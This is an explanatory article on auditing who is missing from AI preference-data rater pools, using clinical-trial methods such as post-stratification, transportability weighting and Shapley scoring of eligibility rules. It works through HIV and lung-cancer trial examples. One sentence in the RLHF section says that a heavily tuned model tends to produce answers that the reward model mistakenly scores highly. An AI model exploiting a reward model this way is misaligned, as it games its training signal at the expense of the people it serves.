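# Who is missing from AI alignment data, and how methods from clinical trials can audit it

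## How raters shape a model, and how trials define who is represented

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want them to. For large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, much of this work depends on human judgement. Developers first train a model to predict text, then show people its answers and adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. These people are called raters (many papers say annotators or labelers), and the raters who contributed to a dataset are its rater pool. Some raters work for data vendors and some volunteer, and they are rarely a random sample of the people who will use the model.

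Medicine has a similar problem. A clinical trial enrols patients who meet its entry rules, reach a participating hospital and agree to take part, and doctors then apply the result to patients outside that group. Statisticians and epidemiologists have built methods to measure the gap between the two groups and, under stated assumptions, to correct for it. Few researchers have yet applied these methods to alignment data. Doing so means asking who is absent from a rater pool, whether their absence changed the result, and whether researchers could correct for it afterwards.

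### From a prompt to a tuned model

A preference dataset contains prompts, candidate answers, and raters' choices among those answers or scores for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. When asked who the South African president was, the model Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's answer, and the dataset keeps the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

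Much of this data comes from paid work. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement. A developer contracts with a vendor, they agree on long written instructions, and the vendor's workers compare answers, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce the scale to a plain win or loss before training, though the winning answer may still be wrong. A smaller contract costs about $500,000, and a typical one runs for six weeks. Outsiders seldom get to inspect the resulting data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. The labels are also not ground truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable people disagree, and some raters reward confidence even when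 the answer is wrong.

The next step is usually a reward model, which developers train on the preference dataset to predict which answer raters would prefer. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The standard link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

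Here *y_w* is the winning answer and *y_l* the losing one. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and an answer two points ahead about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them.

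Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the tuned model close to its starting version, because a model that changes too much tends to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues give the derivation. Write π for the model under training, π_ref for its starting version and τ for the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/τ). Solving for the reward gives τ times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt meet in the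 Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Developers can fit this to the choices directly. The reward has become implicit, but the raters' choices drive the result as before.

### What pooling everyone's choices assumes

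*r*(*x*, *y*) has no term for the rater, so all the choices feed a single score, as if every rater had the same underlying taste plus random noise. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters can bias the reward and leave the tuned model poorly aligned with its target population. The target population is the people to whom the model's makers intend the result to apply, such as US adults or a product's users.

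The mix of raters can change which answer the fitted reward favors, even if no one's opinion changes. Suppose 70 of 100 raters belong to group A, whose members pick a blunt answer over a diplomatic one 80% of the time. The other 30 belong to group B, whose members pick the blunt answer 20% of the time. Together they pick it 62% of the time, so its fitted reward is about 0.49 higher than the diplomatic answer's. If the product's users split evenly between the groups, the correct figure is 50% and the rewards should be equal. If 70% of users belong to group B, the correct figure is 38% and the diplomatic answer's reward should be about 0.49 higher.

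Post-stratification is an easy correction here. It estimates the choice rate within each group, then averages the rates, weighted by each group's share of the target population. This requires a record of who the raters were and trustworthy population figures. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), which adapts population weighting to training data, lists both requirements among its limitations. Its test used simulated raters of only two types.

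Without such a record, the raters' choices may not reveal the problem. A 62% win rate looks the same whether two camps disagree or everyone leans mildly one way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

Pooling raters' preferences is in effect a voting rule. According to work that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites, the fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it, so the result depends on who votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the pooled score is not a neutral "human preference", and that DPO has the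 same problem because it also lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that whether an unrepresentative pool is a fault depends on what the raters are there to do. If they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the best rater is whoever best predicts the designers' view, and need not resemble the public. If they supply evidence about a fact, expertise matters most, though a representative pool needs no special expertise to show what a community finds offensive. Coyne's third possibility is that raters hold some authority over the system, like a small legislature, which depends on their being a random or representative selection of the population. In practice, the raters' role depends largely on their instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment,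 a dataset whose raters were asked for their individual opinions, and notes that "preference" collection often uses an external rubric instead. Unrepresentative raters can apply a rubric well, but they cannot so easily stand in for other people's opinions.

### How a trial loses people

A trial reports results for the people who remain after several stages of selection. The first stage narrows the target population to the source population, the people from whom investigators recruit. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives a dental example in which the target population might be all adults with gum disease or at risk of it, and the source population the patients attending one health system's clinics. Eligibility criteria, the rules that decide who may enter a trial (or a rater pool), then exclude part of the source population. Staff invite some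 of the people who remain, some of those invited consent, and some of those who consent stay to the end.

Patel, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating potential disparities in clinical trial eligibility and enrollment*, traced these steps for 1,446 new patients with gastrointestinal or head and neck cancers at a Michigan cancer centre. Of these, 305 were eligible for one of the 41 open trials, 154 had a documented offer, and 90 enrolled. Different groups were lost at different steps. In the gastrointestinal group, the odds of eligibility for patients aged 75 or over were about a third of those for patients under 65. In the head and neck group, women were less often eligible than men, but that gap nearly disappeared after adjustment for factors such as the site and stage of the cancer. Even after adjustment, eligible women had a fifth of the odds of a documented offer that eligible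 men had. This estimate is rough (95% interval 0.05 to 0.73), and doctors may have made offers they did not write down. Still, an audit of the eligibility criteria alone would have missed this gap.

The group shrinks further because many eligible patients do not consent. Across the 25 studies in *Does Random Treatment Assignment Cause Harm to Research Participants?*, between 29% and 89% of eligible patients agreed to randomisation, with an average of 45%. *Opportunities for Participation in Randomized Controlled Trials for Patients with Multiple Myeloma* reports that 42% of eligible patients with this blood cancer consented when newly diagnosed, but only 7% did once the disease had returned or resisted treatment.

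Those who consent may also be healthier. Lasch, Weber and Koch (2019) checked this for TASTE, a heart-attack trial, in *On the levels of patient selection in registry-based randomized controlled trials*. TASTE recruited through a mostly Swedish registry, so it had baseline records for the patients it did not enrol. Signs of heart failure were present in 6.6% of the 7,244 enrolled patients and 16.9% of the 4,712 eligible patients outside the trial. More than a third of those outside had been unable to give oral consent, mainly because they were too ill. The trial's investigators had nevertheless called it "truly representative" of heart-attack patients in their region. Lasch and colleagues rejected that conclusion, and the baseline figures support them.

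More patients leave after allocation, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cautions that those whom investigators exclude at this stage are unlikely to represent all participants. Under the guideline itself, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports of randomised trials should include the eligibility criteria and a diagram of participant flow. Records of the early steps are still often poor. In *Development of a framework to improve the process of recruitment*, Wilson, Rooshenas and colleagues (2018) examined the screening logs of eight trials and found that only three trials had systematically recorded why people had not enrolled.

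The participation-to-prevalence ratio, a common summary of representation, divides a group's share of participants by its share of the target population. Neiberg, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Are older adult research participants representative of the general population?*, computed it for 3,671 people in 19 studies at a North Carolina medical school. They count anything from 0.8 to 1.2 as proportional. People aged 75 or over made up 18% of participants and 29% of older residents nearby, a ratio of 0.6. People with at least some college education made up 80% of participants and 24% of residents, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio is only as accurate as its denominator. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* notes that disease prevalence figures partly reflect who sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis. The ratio also doesn't show whether an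 imbalance altered the trial's result.

### When a result carries over to other people

That depends on effect modifiers, the characteristics that a result varies with. If a drug works equally well at 50 and at 80, having too few 80-year-olds in the trial does not distort the estimated effect. For preference data, an effect modifier is any rater characteristic that preferences vary with, such as group membership in the example of blunt and diplomatic answers. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) cites earlier work in which bias from a mismatch of populations could exceed bias from flaws within the study.

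Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, distinguish generalizability, which means extending a result to the population the participants came from, from transportability, which means extending it to a different population. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, illustrate the difference with the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin. Applying its result to male American doctors who did not take part is generalizing, while applying it to American men who are not doctors is transporting. Similarly, ratings from a pool of American raters may or may not generalize to American users, but a developer who releases a model trained on those ratings in India is transporting them. The terms are not used uniformly, and *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* treats generalizability as a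 special case of transportability. The methods for both are much the same.

According to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), transporting a trial's findings to a target population requires two assumptions beyond those of the trial itself. The first is that, among people who match on the measured characteristics, taking part is unrelated to the result. No test can confirm this, and researchers can only make it credible by measuring the strongest known effect modifiers. The second is overlap, or positivity, which means that every relevant kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the sample. Researchers can check overlap in the data. It does no harm if the sample also includes kinds of people whom the target population lacks.

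Where both assumptions hold, an analyst can weight the participants to resemble the target population, or fit an outcome model that predicts results from people's characteristics and apply it to that population. A doubly robust estimator combines the weighting model and the outcome model, and is valid if either is good enough. It does not correct for an effect modifier that nobody measured.

### Trials and rater pools side by side

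Most parts of a trial have a counterpart in making a preference dataset, though some matches are loose. The attention check in the last row is a planted question that shows whether a rater is reading carefully.

| Clinical trial | Preference dataset | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Rater | The patient receives the treatment; a rater often judges answers for other people's use |
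| Eligibility criterion | Screening test | Trial criteria mostly concern health; a screening test may measure agreement with the developer |
| Treatment arms | Candidate answers | A patient usually receives one treatment; a rater sees all the answers |
| Outcome | Choice or score | An outcome may be a death or a recovery; a choice is a judgement |
| Dropout | Failed attention check | Patients often leave by themselves; the developer removes the rater |

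Trials and rater data differ mainly in what they estimate. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023) argue in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* that trial patients are a convenience sample, so the median survival in one arm is a poor guide to survival in any wider population. Random allocation still makes the comparison between arms fair, and the difference between them may hold in other populations if the treatment acts through the same mechanism there. Suppose a drug raises recovery from 40% to 50% in younger patients and from 20% to 30% in older ones. The gain is ten percentage points for any mix of ages, although the recovery rate depends heavily on the mix.

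A preference dataset records the judgements themselves. The 62% in the earlier example is like the recovery rate within one arm of a trial, and it moved with every change in the mix of raters. Choosing between two answers is also a comparison, but each rater makes it by their own standards, and showing the answers in random order does not account for the standards of people who are absent. A skewed pool therefore biases the result wherever preferences differ by group. Trials differ only in degree, since treatment effects vary too, and the stability that Msaouel and colleagues describe is an assumption. A skewed pool would probably do little damage where groups agree, such as on the name of South Africa's president.

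### Four ways of being missing

Some people are missing from alignment data because they could never have been recruited. Survey researchers call this coverage error, which *TED-On* (2019) explains as a mismatch between the target population and the sampling frame, the list used to represent it. If a vendor recruits in only five countries, residents of a sixth have no chance of becoming raters. The overlap assumption then fails, and weighting cannot correct the gap because the data include no one from that country. Developers must collect new data or extrapolate from people they believe to be similar.

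Other people are reachable and willing, but an eligibility criterion screens them out. If it excludes everyone in a group, there is no overlap for that group, just as when a country is missing. When it excludes most of a group, the few who passed can be weighted up, but the estimates will be noisy, and weighting works only if those few think like the people who were screened out. That is hard to believe when the screening test rewarded agreement with the developer, as it did for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Changing the criterion before collecting data is more reliable than weighting afterward.

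People also drop out by declining the invitation, quitting partway, or being removed after failing an attention check. The paper *balance* (2023), on survey-weighting software, uses the term non-response error for the first group. Weights can correct for dropout if the people who left resemble those who stayed on the recorded characteristics. Webster-Clark and colleagues advise combining these weights with the population weights when the losses are substantial and related to the outcome. Correcting for dropout requires a record of who left, and the screening logs that Wilson and colleagues examined suggest that even trials often lack one.

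A group can also supply its exact share of raters and still have its choices disappear in a majority vote or an average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and style, and who gets a model that is wrong on all three. Neither better recruitment nor post-stratification fixes this. If a tenth of the target population prefers an answer, correct weights give those people a tenth of the say, and their answer may still lose. Developers would have to aggregate differently, and Liu and colleagues list possible targets: an average over everyone, a separate reward for each subgroup, a personalised reward, or a robust aggregate. They see deciding which of these to estimate as the central statistical challenge, ahead of fitting a richer model.

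## Reweighting an HIV trial to the US population with HIV

ACTG 320 was an American HIV trial that enrolled 1,156 patients between January 1996 and January 1997. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and all the patients had CD4 counts below 200 cells per cubic millimetre, a sign of advanced disease. Investigators randomly assigned 577 patients to three drugs, including a protease inhibitor, and 579 to two drugs without it. Over the following year, patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died at about half the rate of those on two.

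Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, used estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to ask what the same comparison would have shown among people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. Compared with that population, the trial had too few women, young adults and Black patients. The shortage of women was modest. In a later reanalysis, *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs* (2021), women made up around 20% of the trial's participants and 25% of people living with HIV in the country (280,000 of 1.1 million). The participation-to-prevalence ratio was therefore roughly 0.8, at the bottom of the range that Neiberg and colleagues count as proportional.

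As Degtiar and Rose (2022) describe in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, Cole and Stuart grouped people in both the trial and the US population by the combination of sex, race and age group, then used the counts to model each group's probability of being in the trial. A participant's weight is the inverse of that probability, so someone from a group half as likely to enrol counts twice as much. The method needs only a table of counts from the target population, not individual records, but the table must break down the population by all three characteristics together. Of the women in ACTG 320, 46% were African-American, so giving women more weight also changes the racial mix, and separate corrections for sex and race could overshoot.

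Before weighting, the hazard ratio was 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.77. (A hazard ratio compares two groups' event rates among patients who have not yet had an event, and 1 means no difference.) After weighting, it was 0.57, with an interval from 0.33 to 1.00. The estimated reduction in hazard from the three-drug combination fell from 49% to 43%, a small change given the uncertainty in both estimates. The loss of precision is more noticeable, since the new interval is about 30% wider on the logarithmic scale, where such intervals are roughly symmetric. An unweighted trial with fewer than 700 patients might have produced an interval that wide.

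Reweighting can also increase the estimated benefit of a treatment. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* extended a 150-patient trial of depression care after heart attacks and similar events to two groups drawn from national health records. The estimated benefit was larger in both groups than in the trial.

### Two formulas from one argument

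Let *S* = 1 mark the trial's participants and *S* = 0 a sample of the target population. *A* is the treatment, *Y* the outcome, and *Z* the measured characteristics, such as age and sex. *Y*ᵃ is the outcome a person would have under treatment *a*. The aim is the average of *Y*ᵃ in the target population for each treatment, and the treatment effect is the difference between those averages. The target sample supplies *Z* but no outcomes, so the outcomes have to come from the trial:

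$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y^a \mid S=0] &= \sum_z E[Y^a \mid Z=z,\, S=0]\;P(z \mid S=0)\\
&= \sum_z E[Y^a \mid Z=z,\, S=1]\;P(z \mid S=0)\\
&= \sum_z E[Y \mid A=a,\, Z=z,\, S=1]\;P(z \mid S=0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the target population into groups with the same *Z* and averages over them. The second replaces each group with trial participants who have the same *Z*. This step requires overlap. It also requires exchangeability, which means that taking part in the trial is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same *Z*. The third line replaces hypothetical outcomes with recorded ones, which random assignment justifies provided that the treatment and the outcome are the same things in both populations.

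The last line already uses the outcome-model method, which statisticians call standardisation. The analyst predicts the outcome of every person in the target sample under each treatment, then averages the predictions for each treatment.

Weighting comes from rewriting one term. By Bayes' rule,

$$
P(z \mid S=0) = P(z \mid S=1)\times\frac{P(S=0 \mid z)}{P(S=1 \mid z)}\times\frac{P(S=1)}{P(S=0)}
$$

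The final factor is the same for everyone, so it cancels once the analyst divides by the sum of the weights. The middle factor is the odds of being outside the trial, or the inverse of the odds of being in it. Each participant receives it as a weight *w*, and the estimate for treatment *a* is a weighted average over the participants who received that treatment:

$$
\hat{E}[Y^a \mid S=0] = \frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(S=0 \mid z_i)}{P(S=1 \mid z_i)}
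$$

These weights are used to transport a result. Cole and Stuart instead used the inverse probability of participation, which suits a trial whose participants belong to the target population. The two methods give nearly the same weights when the trial is small and the population is large. For example, a person with a 2% chance of taking part gets a weight of 50 under Cole and Stuart's method and 49 under the other.

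*Data integration in causal inference* (Shi, Pan and Miao, 2022) derives both methods from the same assumptions. If *Z* sorts people into a few groups and the trial has members of each in both arms, the two methods give identical answers when every group is estimated separately. The answers can differ when *Z* includes a variable such as exact age, because the analyst then has to model either the outcome or participation, and the model may be wrong. Weighting becomes unstable when a few participants carry very large weights. Standardisation's estimates look more stable, but Degtiar and Rose warn that it extrapolates heavily where the trial has few people, often without a wider interval to reflect the added uncertainty.

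*Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two transport methods in a simulation. The simulated experiment tested whether AI assistance helps people find defects in code. The benefit shrank with experience, and experienced engineers were less likely to take part. Each of 50 runs had about 175 participants and 825 people outside the experiment. The simple difference between the arms greatly overstated the true effect. Both transport methods came close to the true effect, but the weighted estimates varied much more from run to run. The test was easy because the simulation had only one effect modifier and both methods had access to it.

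### Which assumptions anyone can check

Overlap is the easiest to examine. Analysts can compare the two samples' average age, share of women or estimated probabilities of taking part. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* recommends looking for extreme weights and a small effective sample size (the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision). Degtiar and Rose also describe an index by the statistician Elizabeth Tipton that runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, analysts sort people into bins by their probability of taking part, multiply the two samples' shares in each bin, take the square root of each product and add up the results. A score above 0.9 suggests that the study generalizes well, and one below 0.5 suggests serious difficulty.

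An analyst can find evidence against exchangeability but can never conclusively confirm it. If some people in the target population received one of the trial's treatments and their outcomes are on record, the analyst can reweight the trial patients on that treatment and compare the two groups' outcomes. A mismatch points to an unmeasured difference between the groups, or to treatments or outcomes that differed. Agreement is reassuring, but only about the treatment that both groups received. The analyst cannot use a formula to decide whether the treatment and outcome match, because that is mostly a question about medical practice.

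ACTG 320 has all of these problems. Its patients enrolled a decade before the target year of 2006, and by then doctors would no longer normally choose the two-drug treatment. The CDC's figures gave Cole and Stuart age, sex and race but not CD4 counts. The missing CD4 counts are a bigger problem, because the trial excluded anyone with a count of 200 or above, and many people with HIV have one. If the benefit depends on how far the disease has advanced, weighting by age, sex and race cannot correct for that exclusion. The 0.57 is most safely read as an estimate for a group of patients with advanced disease whose demographic make-up matches that of the US population with HIV.

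*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* offers a partial solution when a trial measured a modifier but the target data did not. The analyst estimates from the trial how the effect varies with the modifier, then tries a range of plausible values for the modifier's distribution in the target population. ACTG 320 has no data for estimating that variation at CD4 counts above 200. The 2021 reanalysis instead used two research cohorts as its target samples: CNICS, with over 27,000 adults from eight American clinical sites, and WIHS, with 4,129 women from six. These cohorts have much more detailed clinical data than a CDC table, but the analysts had to assume that each one represented the whole national population it was drawn from.

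Because exchangeability cannot be tested, *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* allows a transported result only to support a trial's own finding, and only if the analysts specified their assumptions and a sensitivity analysis in advance. Retrospective analyses count as exploratory, so Cole and Stuart's is exploratory by that standard.

### ACTG 175 and the patients no trial participant resembled

ACTG 175, an earlier HIV trial, compared treatment with one drug against treatment with two. In *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) transported its result to the women in WIHS, with the CD4 count after 20 weeks as the outcome. Overlap visibly failed, because starting CD4 counts ran from 124 to 771 in the trial data but from 0 to 1,972 in the target sample. The trial provides no evidence about the effect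 for women whose starting counts were outside its range.

Zivich and colleagues split the target effect into two parts:

$$
\psi = \psi_{\text{in}}\,P(\text{in range}) + \psi_{\text{out}}\,P(\text{out of range})
$$

The trial can supply the first effect, ψ_in, and the target sample supplies both probabilities, but the second effect, ψ_out, has to come from another source. Suppose two drugs add 50 cells on average within the range, and 10% of women fall outside it. The overall average is 45 if those women gain nothing and 55 if they gain 100. These averages differ by only 10 cells because the uncovered group is small. With 40% of women outside the range, the same two guesses would give 30 and 70.

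Analysts can restrict the target population to the CD4 range that the trial covers, drop CD4 from the adjustment and assume that it does not modify the effect, or extend a fitted curve past the data. Zivich and colleagues propose modeling the effect outside the trial's range with outside knowledge, such as other studies or pharmacology, and including uncertainty about that model in the final interval. The result is only as reliable as the outside knowledge, but readers can see where it was used.

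*Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) instead restricts the population, keeping only the 367 women from ACTG 175 and removing WIHS participants with starting CD4 counts of 800 or more. This improves overlap, but the result applies to fewer people. A trial may also include too few patients with low counts. *Transporting survival of an HIV clinical trial to the external target populations* (2022) transports the ACTG 175 results to patients in Thailand and southern Ethiopia, whose CD4 counts were significantly lower than those in the trial.

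Each of these analyses required a decision about which characteristics belong in *Z*. Selection diagrams, developed by Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl, can help with that decision. An analyst draws the assumed causes as arrows between variables, then adds a marker pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. If a set of measured characteristics blocks every path from the markers to the outcome once the treatment is set, adjusting for that set is enough. If not, the analyst may be able to use the diagram to derive a different formula, or to show that none exists under the stated assumptions. Sometimes no adjustment is needed. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, two cities differ in their residents' language skills, which rise with age, and age modifies a treatment's effect. If the cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how well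 people learn languages, the trial's result carries over unchanged, and weighting by language skill would introduce an error. The data on language skills could look the same if the cities differed in age, so the choice depends on causal knowledge, which the analyst must supply and the diagram makes explicit.

### The same arithmetic for 100 raters

In a rater pool, *Y* can record whether a rater prefers answer X to another answer. Every rater sees both answers, so there is one average to estimate instead of two. However, the exchangeability assumption is more demanding. Shi and colleagues point out that estimating a treatment effect requires only that the *difference* between treatments be the same for matched people inside and outside the study. A preference rate is a single average rather than a difference, so *Z* has to account for everything that predicts the preference and differs between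 the pool and the target population.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 80 belong to group A and 20 to group B. Group A prefers answer X 60% of the time, and group B prefers it 20% of the time. The target population is half A and half B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Raters who prefer X | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Weight per rater | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 | 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 | |
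| Raters after weighting | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Preferences for X after weighting | 30 | 10 | 40 |

X wins in the pool with 52% but loses in the target population with 40%. Standardisation gives the same 40% directly, as half of 60% plus half of 20%. The method extends from comparing two answers to ranking many models.

The correction costs precision. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

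$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.625^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{156.25} = 64
$$

So the 100 weighted raters give about as precise an estimate as 64 equally weighted raters would. If only five raters came from group B, each of the five would have a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would fall to 19.

Even an effective sample size of 64 may overstate the precision here, because half of the weighted result depends on 20 people. The 95% interval around X's weighted share of 40% runs from about 30% to 50%, so the evidence that X loses is borderline. If eight of group B's raters had chosen X instead of four, the weighted result would have been a tie. A developer who cared about this comparison would do better to recruit more group B raters than to refine the weights.

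Tipton's index would not have revealed this problem. With the two groups as its bins, the index is √(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.95, well inside the range that suggests a study generalizes well. The index measures how similar two populations are, so it reflects the moderate difference in composition here but not the large difference in preference between the groups. Degtiar and Rose note that, in general, such measures need to be accompanied by a test of whether the effect varies with the characteristics that differ.

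Weighting can also make an estimate less accurate. Suppose the 20 raters from group B are unusual, perhaps because the vendor recruited them all from one city, and 70% of group B as a whole would choose X. The true figure for the target population is then 65%. The raw figure of 52% is 13 points too low but still puts the right option ahead, while the weighted figure is 25 points too low and puts the wrong one ahead. No one could detect this error from the 100 responses alone.

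### Whether representativeness matters at all

Some epidemiologists think pursuing representative samples is misguided. In their 2013 article *Why Representativeness Should Be Avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch argued that scientists generalize by working out how a cause operates and under what conditions. Biologists learn a great deal from laboratory animals that aren't a representative sample of any population. A representative sample can even make an effect harder to study. If a study copies the population's age structure, its smallest age groups contain few people, and investigators will struggle to tell whether the effect differs there. Equal numbers in each group would help. Restricting a study to similar people can also make it easier to compare like with like.

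More recent writing keeps much of this argument. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* calls representativeness neither necessary nor sufficient for applying a result elsewhere, and asks investigators to identify and measure the effect modifiers instead. Bashir and colleagues show why representativeness isn't sufficient with an invented example in which large, fully representative surveys find that people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. Wealth and education explain the pattern, so a better sample would only measure the misleading association more accurately.

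The weighting formulas also support part of the objection. A pool with 50 raters from each group does not represent a population that is 80% A and 20% B, but a developer can weight it to that population and keep an effective sample size of about 74. The estimate for group B then rests on 50 people, instead of the 20 in a proportional sample of the same size. Over-recruiting small groups is therefore often a good idea.

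The objection is much weaker when the aim is to describe a population. In early 2021 a survey of US Facebook users drew about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. According to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points against the CDC's benchmark, while a carefully run online panel with about 1,000 weekly responses came close to the benchmark. The Facebook survey also tracked changes over time poorly and ranked the states badly, so its error did not cancel out in comparisons. Similarly, a skewed rater pool may get the ranking of answers wrong as well as the percentages.

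Selective participation can also distort studies of causes and associations. UK Biobank, a health study of over 500,000 British volunteers, enrolled only 5.5% of the people it invited, and they were healthier and better educated than the population. When researchers reweighted the volunteers to resemble the people invited, nearly all the associations they examined between pairs of demographic variables shifted, and some changed sign. This is evidence against assuming that relationships between variables generally survive selective participation. It does not refute Rothman and colleagues on trials, because these associations did not come from randomised comparisons.

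Which answer a public prefers is a descriptive question, like how many people have had a vaccine. An experiment on whether confident wording makes raters overlook errors could reasonably begin with a narrow group, because it aims to find a mechanism. But a developer who lets the majority of a pool of raters set a model's default answer is relying on how common a preference is, and needs either a representative pool or one that covers every relevant group and records enough about its members to weight their answers.

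## Eligibility criteria in lung-cancer trials

Weighting could not replace the patients excluded by ACTG 320's CD4 limit, so it is better for designers to question such criteria before a trial begins. Lung-cancer trials have many of them. *ICTIS*, a paper that scores trials on inclusivity, cites an analysis of 5,005 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind. Three criteria together would have excluded 48% of them: a previous or second cancer, cancer that had spread to the brain, and poor kidney function.

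Trial Pathfinder, an open-source program that Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, estimates how much each eligibility criterion affects a trial's result. *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains why the team, from Stanford and the drug company Genentech, built it. They examined 22 earlier cancer trials with over 11,500 patients and found that the criteria varied between trials even for the same cancer. According to Zou, trial designers had sometimes copied criteria from previous studies.

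The main analysis used the health records of 61,094 American patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. It relied on trial emulation, which means imitating a completed trial with records from ordinary care. An analyst finds patients who received either of the trial's treatments, keeps those who meet its criteria, and compares how long the two groups lived. Doctors chose these treatments, so the analyst must weight the patients to make the groups similar on recorded characteristics. The analyst can then drop criteria and recompute the hazard ratio, because the records include treatments and outcomes for many patients whom the trial would have turned away.

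### Scoring each rule

Dropping one rule at a time can mislead, because rules overlap. Suppose a trial excludes patients who spend most of the day in bed and patients with low levels of a certain blood protein, and both rules exclude the same frail people. With both rules in place, the hazard ratio is 0.70. Dropping either rule alone leaves it at 0.70, so each seems to have no effect, but dropping both raises it to 0.80.

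Trial Pathfinder uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, to deal with this. A rule's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which an analyst could add the rules. In the example, each rule lowers the ratio by 0.10 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second. Each therefore scores −0.05, and the two scores add up to the total change. In general, for rule *i*,

$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[HR(S \cup \{i\}) - HR(S)\big]
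$$

*N* is the full set of rules, *S* is any set of rules that leaves out rule *i*, and *HR*(*S*) is the hazard ratio among patients who satisfy every rule in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the rules in *S* come before rule *i*. A negative value means the rule makes the treatment look more effective, and a value near zero means the rule has little effect.

Trial Pathfinder kept the rules with negative values and dropped the others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, report that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria. Some common rules, such as limits on laboratory results, barely affected the hazard ratio. The looser criteria doubled the eligible pool and lowered the hazard ratio for death by 0.05. (*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening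 time to recruitment* describes the 0.05 as an increase, but a decrease fits a method that keeps only the rules that lower the ratio.)

The result suggests that many excluded patients would have benefited at least as much as those the trials admitted. But the size of the improvement is hard to interpret, because an analyst who chooses eligibility rules that lower the hazard ratio, then reports the ratio from the same records, will tend to overstate the treatment's benefit.

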